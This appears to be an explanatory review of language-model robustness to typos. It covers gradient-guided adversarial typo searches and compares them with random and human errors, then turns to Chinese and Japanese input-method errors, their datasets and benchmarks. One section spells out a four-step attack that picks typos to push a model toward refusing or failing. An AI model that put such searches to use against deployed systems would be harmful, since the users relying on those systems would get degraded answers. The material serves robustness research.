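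An attack that doesn't check every possible typo can also overestimate a model's robustness. The small character-based network that Huang and colleagues tested scored 79.8 percent on clean reviews. They first attacked it with HotFlip, which uses gradients (calculations of how sensitive the model's error is to each part of the input) to estimate which replacements will do the most harm. Accuracy fell to 36.5 percent under HotFlip, and to 10.3 percent when they checked every permitted combination. HotFlip had missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" was enough to flip the rating of "you 've seen them a million times". The network is tiny by current standards, but any attack on a large language model could overestimate robustness in the same way, because none can check all combinations.

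### Chosen typos in reasoning questions

The most relevant experiment for chatbots restricts the search to common typing errors. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, permitted a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. Their program works as follows:

1. Use gradients to find the words in the question with the most influence on the model.
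2. Draw one of these words, a letter in it and a typing error, all at random. Repeat this to get a batch of candidates.
3. Keep the candidate that makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." most probable.
4. Start again from the altered question until it has the planned number of edits.

The third step only approximates the attack's goal, since a typo that makes a refusal more likely doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer. The program also samples only some of the possible typos. For both reasons, the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than the figures in the next table, which are for GSM8K, the set of maths problems. The program needs access to a model's internals, so Gan and colleagues tested the last four models on typos chosen to make Mistral-7B fail.

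| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 26.4 | 22.5 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Eight edits cut Mistral-7B's score by more than half. The score fell less on two broader tests, by about 15 points on BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and 12 on MMLU.

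As a control, Gan and colleagues made the same number of edits from the same list of typing errors, but in random places. The scores below are averages over the three tests.

| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

Typos chosen to make the model fail lowered Mistral-7B's score 4.6 times as much as random typos did. For the other two models, random typos lowered the score by less than one point and chosen typos by more than eight. Most of the drop therefore comes from which typos are selected, and little from having four typos in the question.

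The typos chosen to make Mistral-7B fail hurt Vicuna-33B's performance nearly as much, so the search did not just exploit weaknesses specific to Mistral-7B. It probably found words that any model needs to solve the problem.

GPT-4 lost much less, which Gan and colleagues attribute to a human-like level of comprehension. That conclusion is too strong, because the typos were chosen to make Mistral-7B fail, and a search aimed at GPT-4 itself might have found far more harmful ones. Even with these typos, GPT-4 lost seven points on maths with eight edits, although that figure comes from only 100 questions.

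GPT-4 is also several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a typo search aimed at a leading 2026 model. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests newer models with a weaker form of selection. It groups similar kinds of noise, such as typos and spacing changes, and reports the largest drop in each group. This selects the worst kind of noise for a model but not the worst typo for each question, so the result should lie between an average and a worst case. Claude Opus 4.5's drop from typos and spacing changes was about as large as that of open-weight models.

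A fixed number of edits also produces different noise rates in questions of different lengths. Gan and colleagues print a maths problem of 37 words and an exam question of 12, including its answer options. Four typos in different words would alter 11 percent of the words in the maths problem and 33 percent in the exam question. If errors occurred independently at the rate in Kleinberg and colleagues' advice texts, only about one 37-word message in 5,000 would have four or more.

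### Chosen and random tokens at the same positions

To isolate the effect of the choice of replacement, Chan and colleagues picked random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages and replaced the token at each one in two ways. A HotFlip-style program used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements, tried each, and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. The control put a random token in the same position. They ran the test on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

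| Model and share of tokens | Loss, random | Loss, chosen | Output divergence, random | Output divergence, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Smallest GPT-2, 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5% | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 30% | 8.61 | 9.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on clean text. At the 5 percent rate, random tokens raised it by 0.89 and chosen tokens by 1.46. The larger increase is expected because the program selected tokens that raised the loss. Output divergence is a more independent check, and it was also higher with chosen tokens than with random ones for all six models at both rates.

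With a shortlist of one candidate, the smallest GPT-2's loss at 30 percent was 8.91, only slightly above the 8.52 for random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, the loss was 11.65, so most of the extra damage came from trying many replacements and keeping the worst.

The experiment replaces tokens rather than introducing typos. The program can replace "river" with any entry in the model's vocabulary, even one that shares no letters with it, so a reader may be unable to recover the original word. The experiment is good evidence that choosing replacements to make the model fail adds harm even when the positions stay the same, but the size of the effect may be quite different for misspellings.

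### Three scales of naturalness

Papers on adversarial typos often describe them as natural or realistic. This can mean at least three things:

1. **The edit.** Does each typo look like something a person could type?
2. **The misspelling.** Would a model fitted to human errors give this misspelling a reasonable probability, compared with other misspellings of the same word?
3. **The word.** Do the typos fall on the words that people mistype?

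The second and third scales correspond to two factors in the probability of an error:

P(word w becomes misspelling m) = h(w) × P(m | w).

Here h(w) is the chance that people mistype the word w, and P(m | w) is the chance that they produce the misspelling m when they do.

Most of Gan and colleagues' typos could plausibly occur naturally. "Muxh" for "much" and "szfe" for "safe" are ordinary slips onto a neighbouring key. But this standard is easy to meet because, as Sperduti and Moreo note, any synthetic misspelling could plausibly occur naturally. The extra spaces are more doubtful. Gan and colleagues describe them as accidental double spaces between words, but their printed examples include spaces inside words, such as "object ve" for "objective" and "jer kg" for "jerky". Whitespace errors were also the most common edit in their benchmark.

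Some studies check whether readers still understand the altered text. In Pruthi and colleagues' check, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their original sentiment, and Li and colleagues report that readers correctly understood 94.9 percent of TextBugger's texts. These checks confirm that the original labels are still valid, but they don't test whether anyone would make such typos by accident. Even ratings of how natural a typo looks cover only the first scale.

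An attack can pass the first scale and fail the second, since some single-letter slips are hundreds of times as probable as others, as the example of "acress" showed. Nobody appears to have checked how probable an attack's typos are. Researchers could fit a noise model to half of a set of human errors, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the attack's typos with those it assigns to the other half. The model would have to be broad enough to cover the errors people make. MulTypo, for instance, gives "szfe" a probability of zero because z and a are in different keyboard rows.

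An attack has the most trouble matching human typos on the third scale, because the search picks words for their effect on the model. Suppose a program finds that a model fails on the invented question "How many apples does each of the two children get in total?" whenever "total" loses a letter, and so always writes "toal". The edit looks human because people do drop letters, and "toal" may well be a common way to mistype the word. But if people mistype each of the 12 words equally often, only one error in 12 falls on "total", while the attack puts all of its typos there. By the measure D used earlier to compare error types, 92 percent of the attack's typos would have to move to other words to match the human pattern.

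In Gan and colleagues' counts, nouns received 48.9 percent of the edits, verbs 16.7 percent and adjectives 14.9 percent, while function words received few. In the maths problems, the search edited words such as "many", "each", "two" and "total" more often than their frequency would predict.

It is unclear how much an attacker's choice of words to misspell differs from human behaviour, because no study has measured how often people mistype each word relative to how often they use it. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that typos in informative words affect BERT most, while people more readily recognise typos in frequent, less informative words. If writers correct the typos they notice, the remaining ones may fall on informative words more often than an even spread would suggest, which would bring human errors somewhat closer to an attacker's choices.

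### A bound on harm and a poor forecast

The main argument for adversarial tests is that they put a bound on how badly a model can perform. Tan and colleagues argue that people can't predict which inputs will break a complex model, so tests written by hand overestimate its reliability. They say that if an attack is restricted to a realistic kind of variation, the model's score under attack is a valid lower bound on its performance under that variation. Such a bound is more useful than an average to someone who needs a model to be right every time.

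The bound holds only if the permitted set includes the errors users make and the search finds the worst case. Pruthi and colleagues' set excludes typos in first letters and short words, as well as messages with more typos than the attack allows. HotFlip's search gave a worst case of 36.5 percent for a network whose true worst case was 10.3 percent, so treating its result as a guarantee would have been wrong.

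An incomplete search can still give a bound on a model's average performance. If a program draws k typos for each question from the distribution of human errors and keeps the worst result, that result can't be better than the mean of the k results. An attack would therefore be more informative if it drew its candidates from records of human errors, even if it checked only a small fraction of them.

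An upper bound on the damage from typos can be correct but far above what users experience. With four edits, typos chosen to make the model fail lowered Mistral-7B's score by 11.9 points, while random ones lowered it by 2.6. A company that used the first figure to forecast everyday performance would overestimate the damage several times over, and by even more because most messages have fewer than four typos.

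Adversarial scores can also mislead people choosing between models, because the model that loses less accuracy to random typos may lose more under attack. In tests by Gao and colleagues on eight datasets, a word-based network lost an average of 7 percent of its accuracy to random edits, and a character-based network lost 11 percent. Under the most effective attack on each, they lost 68 and 49 percent, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the attack program ranks whole words for the first network and single characters for the second, and because random edits are not human errors.

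Pruthi and colleagues' results raise the same problem. BERT scored 90.3 percent on clean reviews and a simple word-based network scored 79.2, but under a one-character attack BERT fell to 45.8 percent and the simple network only to 58.6. The simple network treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word, which leaves an attacker few options. On reviews with one random typo, BERT would have to lose more than 11.1 points to fall behind, even if the simple network lost none. A single typo can turn BERT's right answer into a wrong one in only 44.5 percent of the reviews, so at least a quarter of all permitted typos in those reviews would have to do so, which seems unlikely.

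Research on images gives some reason to expect a closer link. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, begin by observing that image classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes but fairly robust to random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both kinds of failure have the same underlying cause, so improving one kind of robustness should also improve the other.

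Training on synthetic typos has helped models more against human typos than against typos chosen to make them fail. In Krone and colleagues' test, training on synthetic misspellings greatly reduced the harm that human misspellings did to BERT's performance. But when Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on reviews with random one-character edits, its accuracy under attack fell from 45.8 to 41.0 percent. In Huang and colleagues' full search, similar training raised accuracy only from 10.3 to 13.7 percent. The tasks differ, but training on random typos seems to make the typos that cause failure rarer without eliminating them, and an attacker needs to find only one.

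## Chinese and Japanese: errors made through input methods

People usually type Chinese and Japanese by sound, using an input method editor (IME) that converts Latin letters into characters. They can press every key correctly and still get the wrong word. The conversion leaves few letters in the finished text for a typo program to swap, and one mistake often changes a whole word.

Typing 参加, the Japanese word for "participation", takes four steps:

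1. The typist enters the sound in Latin letters, "sanka".
2. The IME turns the letters into kana, the Japanese phonetic script (さんか).
3. It lists words with that sound.
4. The typist accepts the first word or picks another.

Chinese typing works much the same way, but without the kana. The typist enters pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and normally leaves out the tones. Mandarin has about 420 syllables if tones are ignored (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2011, *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Chinese Words*). Taiwan's list of common characters has 5,401 entries, so each syllable matches an average of about 13 characters. The IME uses the preceding words to put the most likely characters first.

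The typist can go wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong candidate:** "sanka" is also the sound of 酸化 (oxidation), and the typist picks that.
- **Wrong letters:** the typist enters "sanak", and the IME produces 三亜k, which means nothing.
- **Wrong mode:** the typist forgets to switch the IME off before typing an English word.

The Japanese examples in the table come from Mibayashi and Ohshima's *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, and the Chinese examples come from *READIN* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A swap of neighbouring letters counts as one edit.

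| Keys pressed | Intended | Result | Edits to the keystrokes | Edits to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sanka | 参加 (participation) | 酸化 (oxidation) | 0 | 2 |
| sanak | 参加 (participation) | 三亜k (nonsense) | 1 | 3 |
| minecraft | minecraft | みねｃらｆｔ (nonsense) | 0 | 9 |
| tie | 提额 (raise the limit) | 贴 (stick) | 0 | 2 |
| yjl | 要尽力 (must do one's best) | 药剂量 (drug dose) | 0 | 3 |
| dire | 第二 (second) | 地热 (geothermal heat) | 1 | 2 |

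In four of the six cases, the typist pressed the right keys. "Tie" can be read as one syllable or as two, "ti" and "e", and "yjl" abbreviates both phrases. Edit distance in the finished text therefore shows little about what went wrong at the keyboard.

An IME offers only characters that exist, so no single character in the result looks misspelled. The closest thing to a non-word error is a string of valid characters that doesn't form a word. Typists also see the converted text before they accept it, and a wrong letter that produces 三亜k is much easier to notice than a wrong candidate such as 酸化. Wrong candidates should therefore remain in finished text more often than wrong letters.

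### Characters that sound alike or look alike

People also confuse characters with similar shapes. Many characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound, so characters that sound alike often look alike. For example, 清 (qīng, clear) and 情 (qíng, feeling) have the same right-hand component.

Liu, Lai and colleagues collected 4,172 errors from books, school essays and websites, and asked two native speakers to classify them. Of these errors, 76 percent involved similar sound, 46 percent involved similar shape, and 29 percent involved both.

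A sound-based IME offers a lookalike character only if it also has the right sound. Lookalikes with a different sound come from handwriting, or from a shape-based IME such as Cangjie, where the typist enters a code for a character's parts. Liu, Lai and colleagues used Cangjie codes to calculate how similar two characters look, but did not count errors made by people who type with Cangjie.

Sound-based errors are more common than shape-based ones even in handwriting. Among 1,645 errors from handwritten essays by middle-school students in Taipei, 79.9 percent involved similar sound and 30.7 percent similar shape. Sound-based IMEs are therefore not the only cause of sound-based errors, though Liu, Lai and colleagues suggest that years of typing by sound may have affected how the students remember words. The true share of shape-based errors is probably higher, because the list leaves out nonexistent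 characters that students wrote, which could not be entered on a computer.

For tests of chatbots, it follows that replacing characters with lookalikes is a poor imitation of someone typing pinyin. It suits handwriting better.

### Chinese error collections

Three small datasets from 2013 to 2015, known as the SIGHAN sets, have long been the main tests of Chinese spelling correction. According to *Towards Real-World Writing Assistance* (2023), the first comes from teenage students' essays and the other two from people learning Chinese as a foreign language. All three use traditional characters. The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) criticises this because research on the task uses simplified characters.

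Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) argue that the SIGHAN errors differ from those native speakers make with an input method editor (IME). One SIGHAN writer wrote 错误 (mistake) as 错勿. The two sound the same, but 错勿 is not a word, and a modern IME is unlikely to suggest it. The researchers' own dataset, CSCD-NS, has 40,000 sentences from the social network Weibo, with errors that are natural in the strict sense and were corrected by hand.

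Only 2.2 percent of the CSCD-NS errors differ from the intended word by more than one letter of pinyin. Of all CSCD-NS errors, 49.4 percent produce another valid word of two or more characters, compared with an average of 23.3 percent in the SIGHAN sets. An example is 不在 (not there) for 不再 (no longer), both pronounced "búzài". Such real-word errors are uncommon among random typos in English.

Although 46 percent of the sentences in CSCD-NS contain errors, this is not the rate on Weibo. Hu, Meng and Zhou first ran an error detector over more than eight million sentences and discarded the 91.2 percent that looked correct. They checked 2,000 of the discarded sentences and found errors in 0.8 percent. The share of all sentences with an error is therefore roughly

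0.088 × 0.46 + 0.912 × 0.008 ≈ 0.048,

or one in 20. The true share may be higher, because the annotators dropped ambiguous sentences and those with complex grammatical errors. The Weibo post that the paper prints as an example reads like a news bulletin, so private messages may also contain more errors.

*Chinese Spelling Correction* describes AlipaySEQ, a set of short mobile search queries with errors from varied input methods and users. This set may be closer to phone typing, although a program generated part of it.

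### Imitating errors with a real IME

Hu, Meng and Zhou also built a noise generator that types into Google's IME. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a word or character in a correct sentence.
2. Take its pinyin, and sometimes change it.
3. Enter the preceding text and then the pinyin into the IME.
4. Take the first suggestion, or the second or third if the first is the original word.
5. Keep the new sentence only if a simple language model finds it sufficiently less probable than the original.

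The last step is necessary because the IME sometimes suggests another word that fits. A BERT model trained only on the generated errors had an F1 score of 40.9 on CSCD-NS without the filter and 46.7 with a suitable one. F1 combines the share of a model's corrections that are right with the share of errors it corrects.

The researchers compared their IME error generator with two older methods, lists of easily confused characters and errors from speech recognition software. They trained BERT on each kind of generated error and then on the real CSCD-NS training sentences. BERT scored 70.4 with the IME errors, 68.4 with the speech recognition errors and 64.5 with the character lists. Training on the real sentences alone gave 65.8, so the character lists did not help.

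The comparison favours the IME method because Hu, Meng and Zhou matched its mix of error types to CSCD-NS, the collection they used for the test. The method still produces more realistic errors than choosing homophones at random, since it uses only words that an IME would suggest in that context. It omits some common habits, such as typing only the first letter of each syllable or using a nine-key keypad on a phone.

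### Language models as Chinese spelling correctors

On the SIGHAN sets, small specialised models often beat larger language models. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) compares several correctors on the 2015 set and two others.

| Model | SIGHAN 2015, F1 | Legal texts (EC-LAW), F1 | MCSC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, a BERT-type model | 83.8 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| MacBERT, a BERT-type model | 83.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |
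| Corrector based on Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Corrector based on Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 |

On the other two sets, both Qwen-based correctors score far higher than both BERT-type models, so a model's SIGHAN score is a poor indicator of how well it corrects Chinese in general. Differences this large probably reflect how closely each model's training matched each test.

Combining a small model with a large one can work better than using either alone. In *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025), the small model ReLM scored 75.2 on a revised version of the 2015 set, the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 scored 61.0, and the two combined scored 79.6. Larger language models did not consistently improve the combination.

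Language models also lose points for sensible corrections. The task requires a correction to have the same number of characters as the error and a similar sound, but Hu, Meng and Zhou found that 82.1 percent of ChatGPT's changes altered the length. In one sentence, the writer typed 仍就 for 仍旧 (still), and ChatGPT changed it to 仍然, which also means "still". That counts as wrong, although ChatGPT evidently understood the sentence. A low correction score is therefore weak evidence that a model would misunderstand a user.

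The type of error made more difference to GPT-4 than to the other models tested. On errors pronounced exactly like the intended text, GPT-4 scored 71.1 when the error did not form a valid longer word and 61.1 when it did. Newer models probably still have this difficulty to some degree.

### READIN: retyped Chinese test sets

READIN tests whether models can still do a task when the text contains IME errors. Si and colleagues had people retype four Chinese test sets, which cover recognising paraphrases, reading comprehension, turning questions into database queries, and translation. Three people, each using a different IME (Microsoft, QQ or Sogou), retyped every text. Their typing errors are elicited, like those in *NoiseQA*.

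READIN's typing conditions raised its error rate. Si and colleagues required about 40 characters per minute, asked people who were much slower to redo the work, and banned corrections. The Levenshtein distance between the retyped and original texts was 17.4 to 18.8 percent of the original length, depending on the test set. This is far above the error rate of finished text. On Weibo, about 1 percent of characters would be wrong even if sentences had only ten characters and each error spoiled two of them.

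The researchers reviewed recordings of 240 retyped sentences from two of the four test sets. In 56 percent of cases, the typist entered the right pinyin but selected the wrong word, and in the other 44 percent the pinyin was wrong. People who could correct their text might well leave a different mix of errors.

Si and colleagues also checked whether their errors look realistic. Two raters compared 160 pairs of sentences. In each pair, a person had retyped one version, and a program had replaced characters in the other with random homophones. The raters judged the retyped version more likely to occur in real use 87.5 percent of the time. The program often changed one character inside a word, such as 病毒 (virus) to 病浊, while people tended to replace the whole word. This is good evidence that random homophones are less realistic than retyped errors, but a more sophisticated generator, such as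 one that uses an IME, might have done much better.

### Why accuracy rose on some retyped questions

READIN's most striking result is on the paraphrase test, in which a model decides whether two customer questions mean the same thing. When the questions were retyped, RoBERTa-wwm, a Chinese model of about BERT's size, did much worse on pairs with the same meaning and much better on pairs with different meanings. The last two columns are calculated from Si and colleagues' results, with equal weight for the two kinds of pair.

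| Text and training | Same meaning, % right | Different meaning, % right | Average | Share of "same" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, ordinary training | 78.92 | 65.75 | 72.3 | 57% |
| Retyped text, ordinary training | 42.75 | 81.87 | 62.3 | 30% |
| Clean text, homophone training | 76.76 | 63.50 | 70.1 | 57% |
| Retyped text, homophone training | 48.31 | 76.56 | 62.4 | 36% |

Si and colleagues explain that the model relies on how many words the two questions have in common. The typists made different errors in each question, which left fewer words in common, so the model answered "different" more often. This raised its score on pairs that did differ in meaning, but it doesn't mean that the errors helped the model understand them.

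The same shift affects the apparent benefit of training on random homophones. That training raised accuracy by 5.6 points on retyped pairs with the same meaning but lowered it by 5.3 points on those with different meanings, so the average hardly changed. MacBERT, the other model in this test, gained about 1.3 points on average.

Homophone training made RoBERTa-wwm worse at reading comprehension. Its score fell from 60.84 to 53.04 on retyped questions and from 69.78 to 59.30 on clean ones. The robustness gap shrank from 8.9 points to 6.3 only because the clean score fell further.

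Representing characters by their sound may be a better approach. Si and colleagues also tried a BERT-type model that splits characters into pinyin, so that homophones are encoded similarly. After homophone training, it got 54.2 percent of the retyped same-meaning pairs right, compared with 49.4 percent for an ordinary BERT trained the same way. They give no result for the pairs with different meanings, so part of this gain could again come from answering "same" more often.

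Running a commercial spelling corrector on the text before giving it to the models helped with translation and database queries. On translation, it raised the BLEU score of retyped text from 16.35 to 17.59, still far below the 23.19 for clean text. All the models in these tests are small and older than today's chatbots, which probably handle these errors much better.

### Japanese errors in Wikipedia and newspapers

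The largest Japanese collection comes from Wikipedia's edit history. Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues (2020), in *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia’s Revision History*, found wrong conversions by using software to work out the pronunciation of each sentence. They kept pairs that sounded the same but had different kanji, the characters Japanese took from Chinese. They could not rely on edit distance because a wrong conversion may share no characters with the intended word. For example, 貼り付け (paste) and 磔 (crucifixion) are both pronounced "haritsuke".

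Of the 526,694 errors collected, 240,219 were wrong kanji conversions. Crowd workers judged 69.8 percent of a sample of the kanji corrections to be right. Some of the rest replaced one acceptable spelling with another. For example, editors often changed 製作 to 制作, and others made the reverse change. Both words are pronounced "seisaku" and mean "production", and few people outside the media industry know the difference.

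The team's second version, described in 田中, 村脇 and colleagues (2021), *日本語Wikipediaの編集履歴に基づく入力誤りデータセットと訂正システムの改良*, has 691,842 sentence pairs and adds conversions with a slightly wrong sound. In one, 理由 (riyuu, reason) has become 龍 (ryuu, dragon), a difference of one missing i. It has 268,114 conversions with exactly the right sound and 28,514 with a slightly wrong one. It also has 9,289 swaps of neighbouring kana in the finished text, not in the letters people typed.

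In this record, conversion errors with the right sound outnumber those with a slightly wrong sound by about nine to one, partly because of the filters. The team used a language model to remove two thirds of the conversions with a slightly wrong sound, but did not apply it to those with the right sound. Before filtering, the ratio was about 3.5 to one. One would expect an imbalance in this direction if typists notice nonsense before they save it.

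Hagiwara and Mita's GitHub corpus is less useful for studying IME errors because many of the frequent edits in its Chinese and Japanese parts correct English words.

Wrong conversions can get past professional editors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Twenty-three involved a wrong kanji with the right sound, most often in a person's name. One article gave the surname Honda as 本田 instead of 本多. Both are real surnames, so only someone who knows the person can spot the mistake.

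The Nikkei team also compared simulated and human errors on the same model. They asked GPT-5.4 to mark wrong words in articles where a program had changed names, numbers, dates and other details, including the kanji in personal names. Its F1 score was 52.0 percent on these articles, but only 16.9 percent on 147 real errors from the printed corrections. Most of these errors are not IME errors. A large difference is not surprising, since the real errors had already escaped human proofreaders, but it shows how much easier simulated errors can be to find.

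### Five simulated errors in Japanese questions

Mibayashi and Ohshima's study is the most direct test of Japanese IME errors on language models. They tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks: JMMLU (exam questions), JCommonsenseQA (common sense) and JamC-QA (Japanese culture). To create letter errors, a program converted Japanese words to Latin letters, changed one or two letters, and converted the result back.

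| Simulated error | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9% |
| Letters swapped before conversion | 参加 (sanka) becomes 三亜k (sanak) | 56.2% |
| Letter replaced before conversion | 乗せる (noseru, place on) becomes の節 (nosetu) | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 現在 (now) becomes 原罪 (original sin) | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | tanh becomes たｎｈ | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and numbers | AI becomes ＡＩ | 61.0% |

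The swaps lowered average accuracy on JCommonsenseQA by about 11 points, and the replacements lowered it by about 12. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy fell by one to four points. Accuracy had less room to fall on JamC-QA, because the models averaged only 42 percent on it and guessing gives 25 percent.

Full-width forms, which are as wide as a Japanese character, are easy to read, so it makes sense that they had little effect. The tiny effect of wrong words is more surprising. In Mibayashi and Ohshima's "original sin" example, the question is which Nintendo console has a controller with eight buttons as of 2024, and the year still makes the meaning clear.

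The sample is too small to measure such an effect precisely. Each benchmark contributed only 128 questions, so a drop of 0.4 points over all 384 is a net loss of about one and a half questions per model.

A more serious problem is that the program replaced only words on a predefined list of homophones, and many questions may not have contained any. On JCommonsenseQA, six of the eleven models had the same score with and without homophone errors, and the other five lost one question each. This would be unlikely if most of the 128 questions had changed. The average loss across all questions was about 0.4 points, so if only 10 percent of the questions contained an error, the loss on those was about four points, nearly as much as the loss from swapped letters. The same caution applies to English words and full-width forms, since many everyday Japanese questions contain no Latin letters or numbers.

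The letter errors have the opposite problem. The program replaced vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, without regard to keyboard layout, and then accepted whatever the conversion produced. A person would often notice a string like 三亜k and retype it. So the errors that did the most harm in this experiment are probably the ones typists are most likely to catch.
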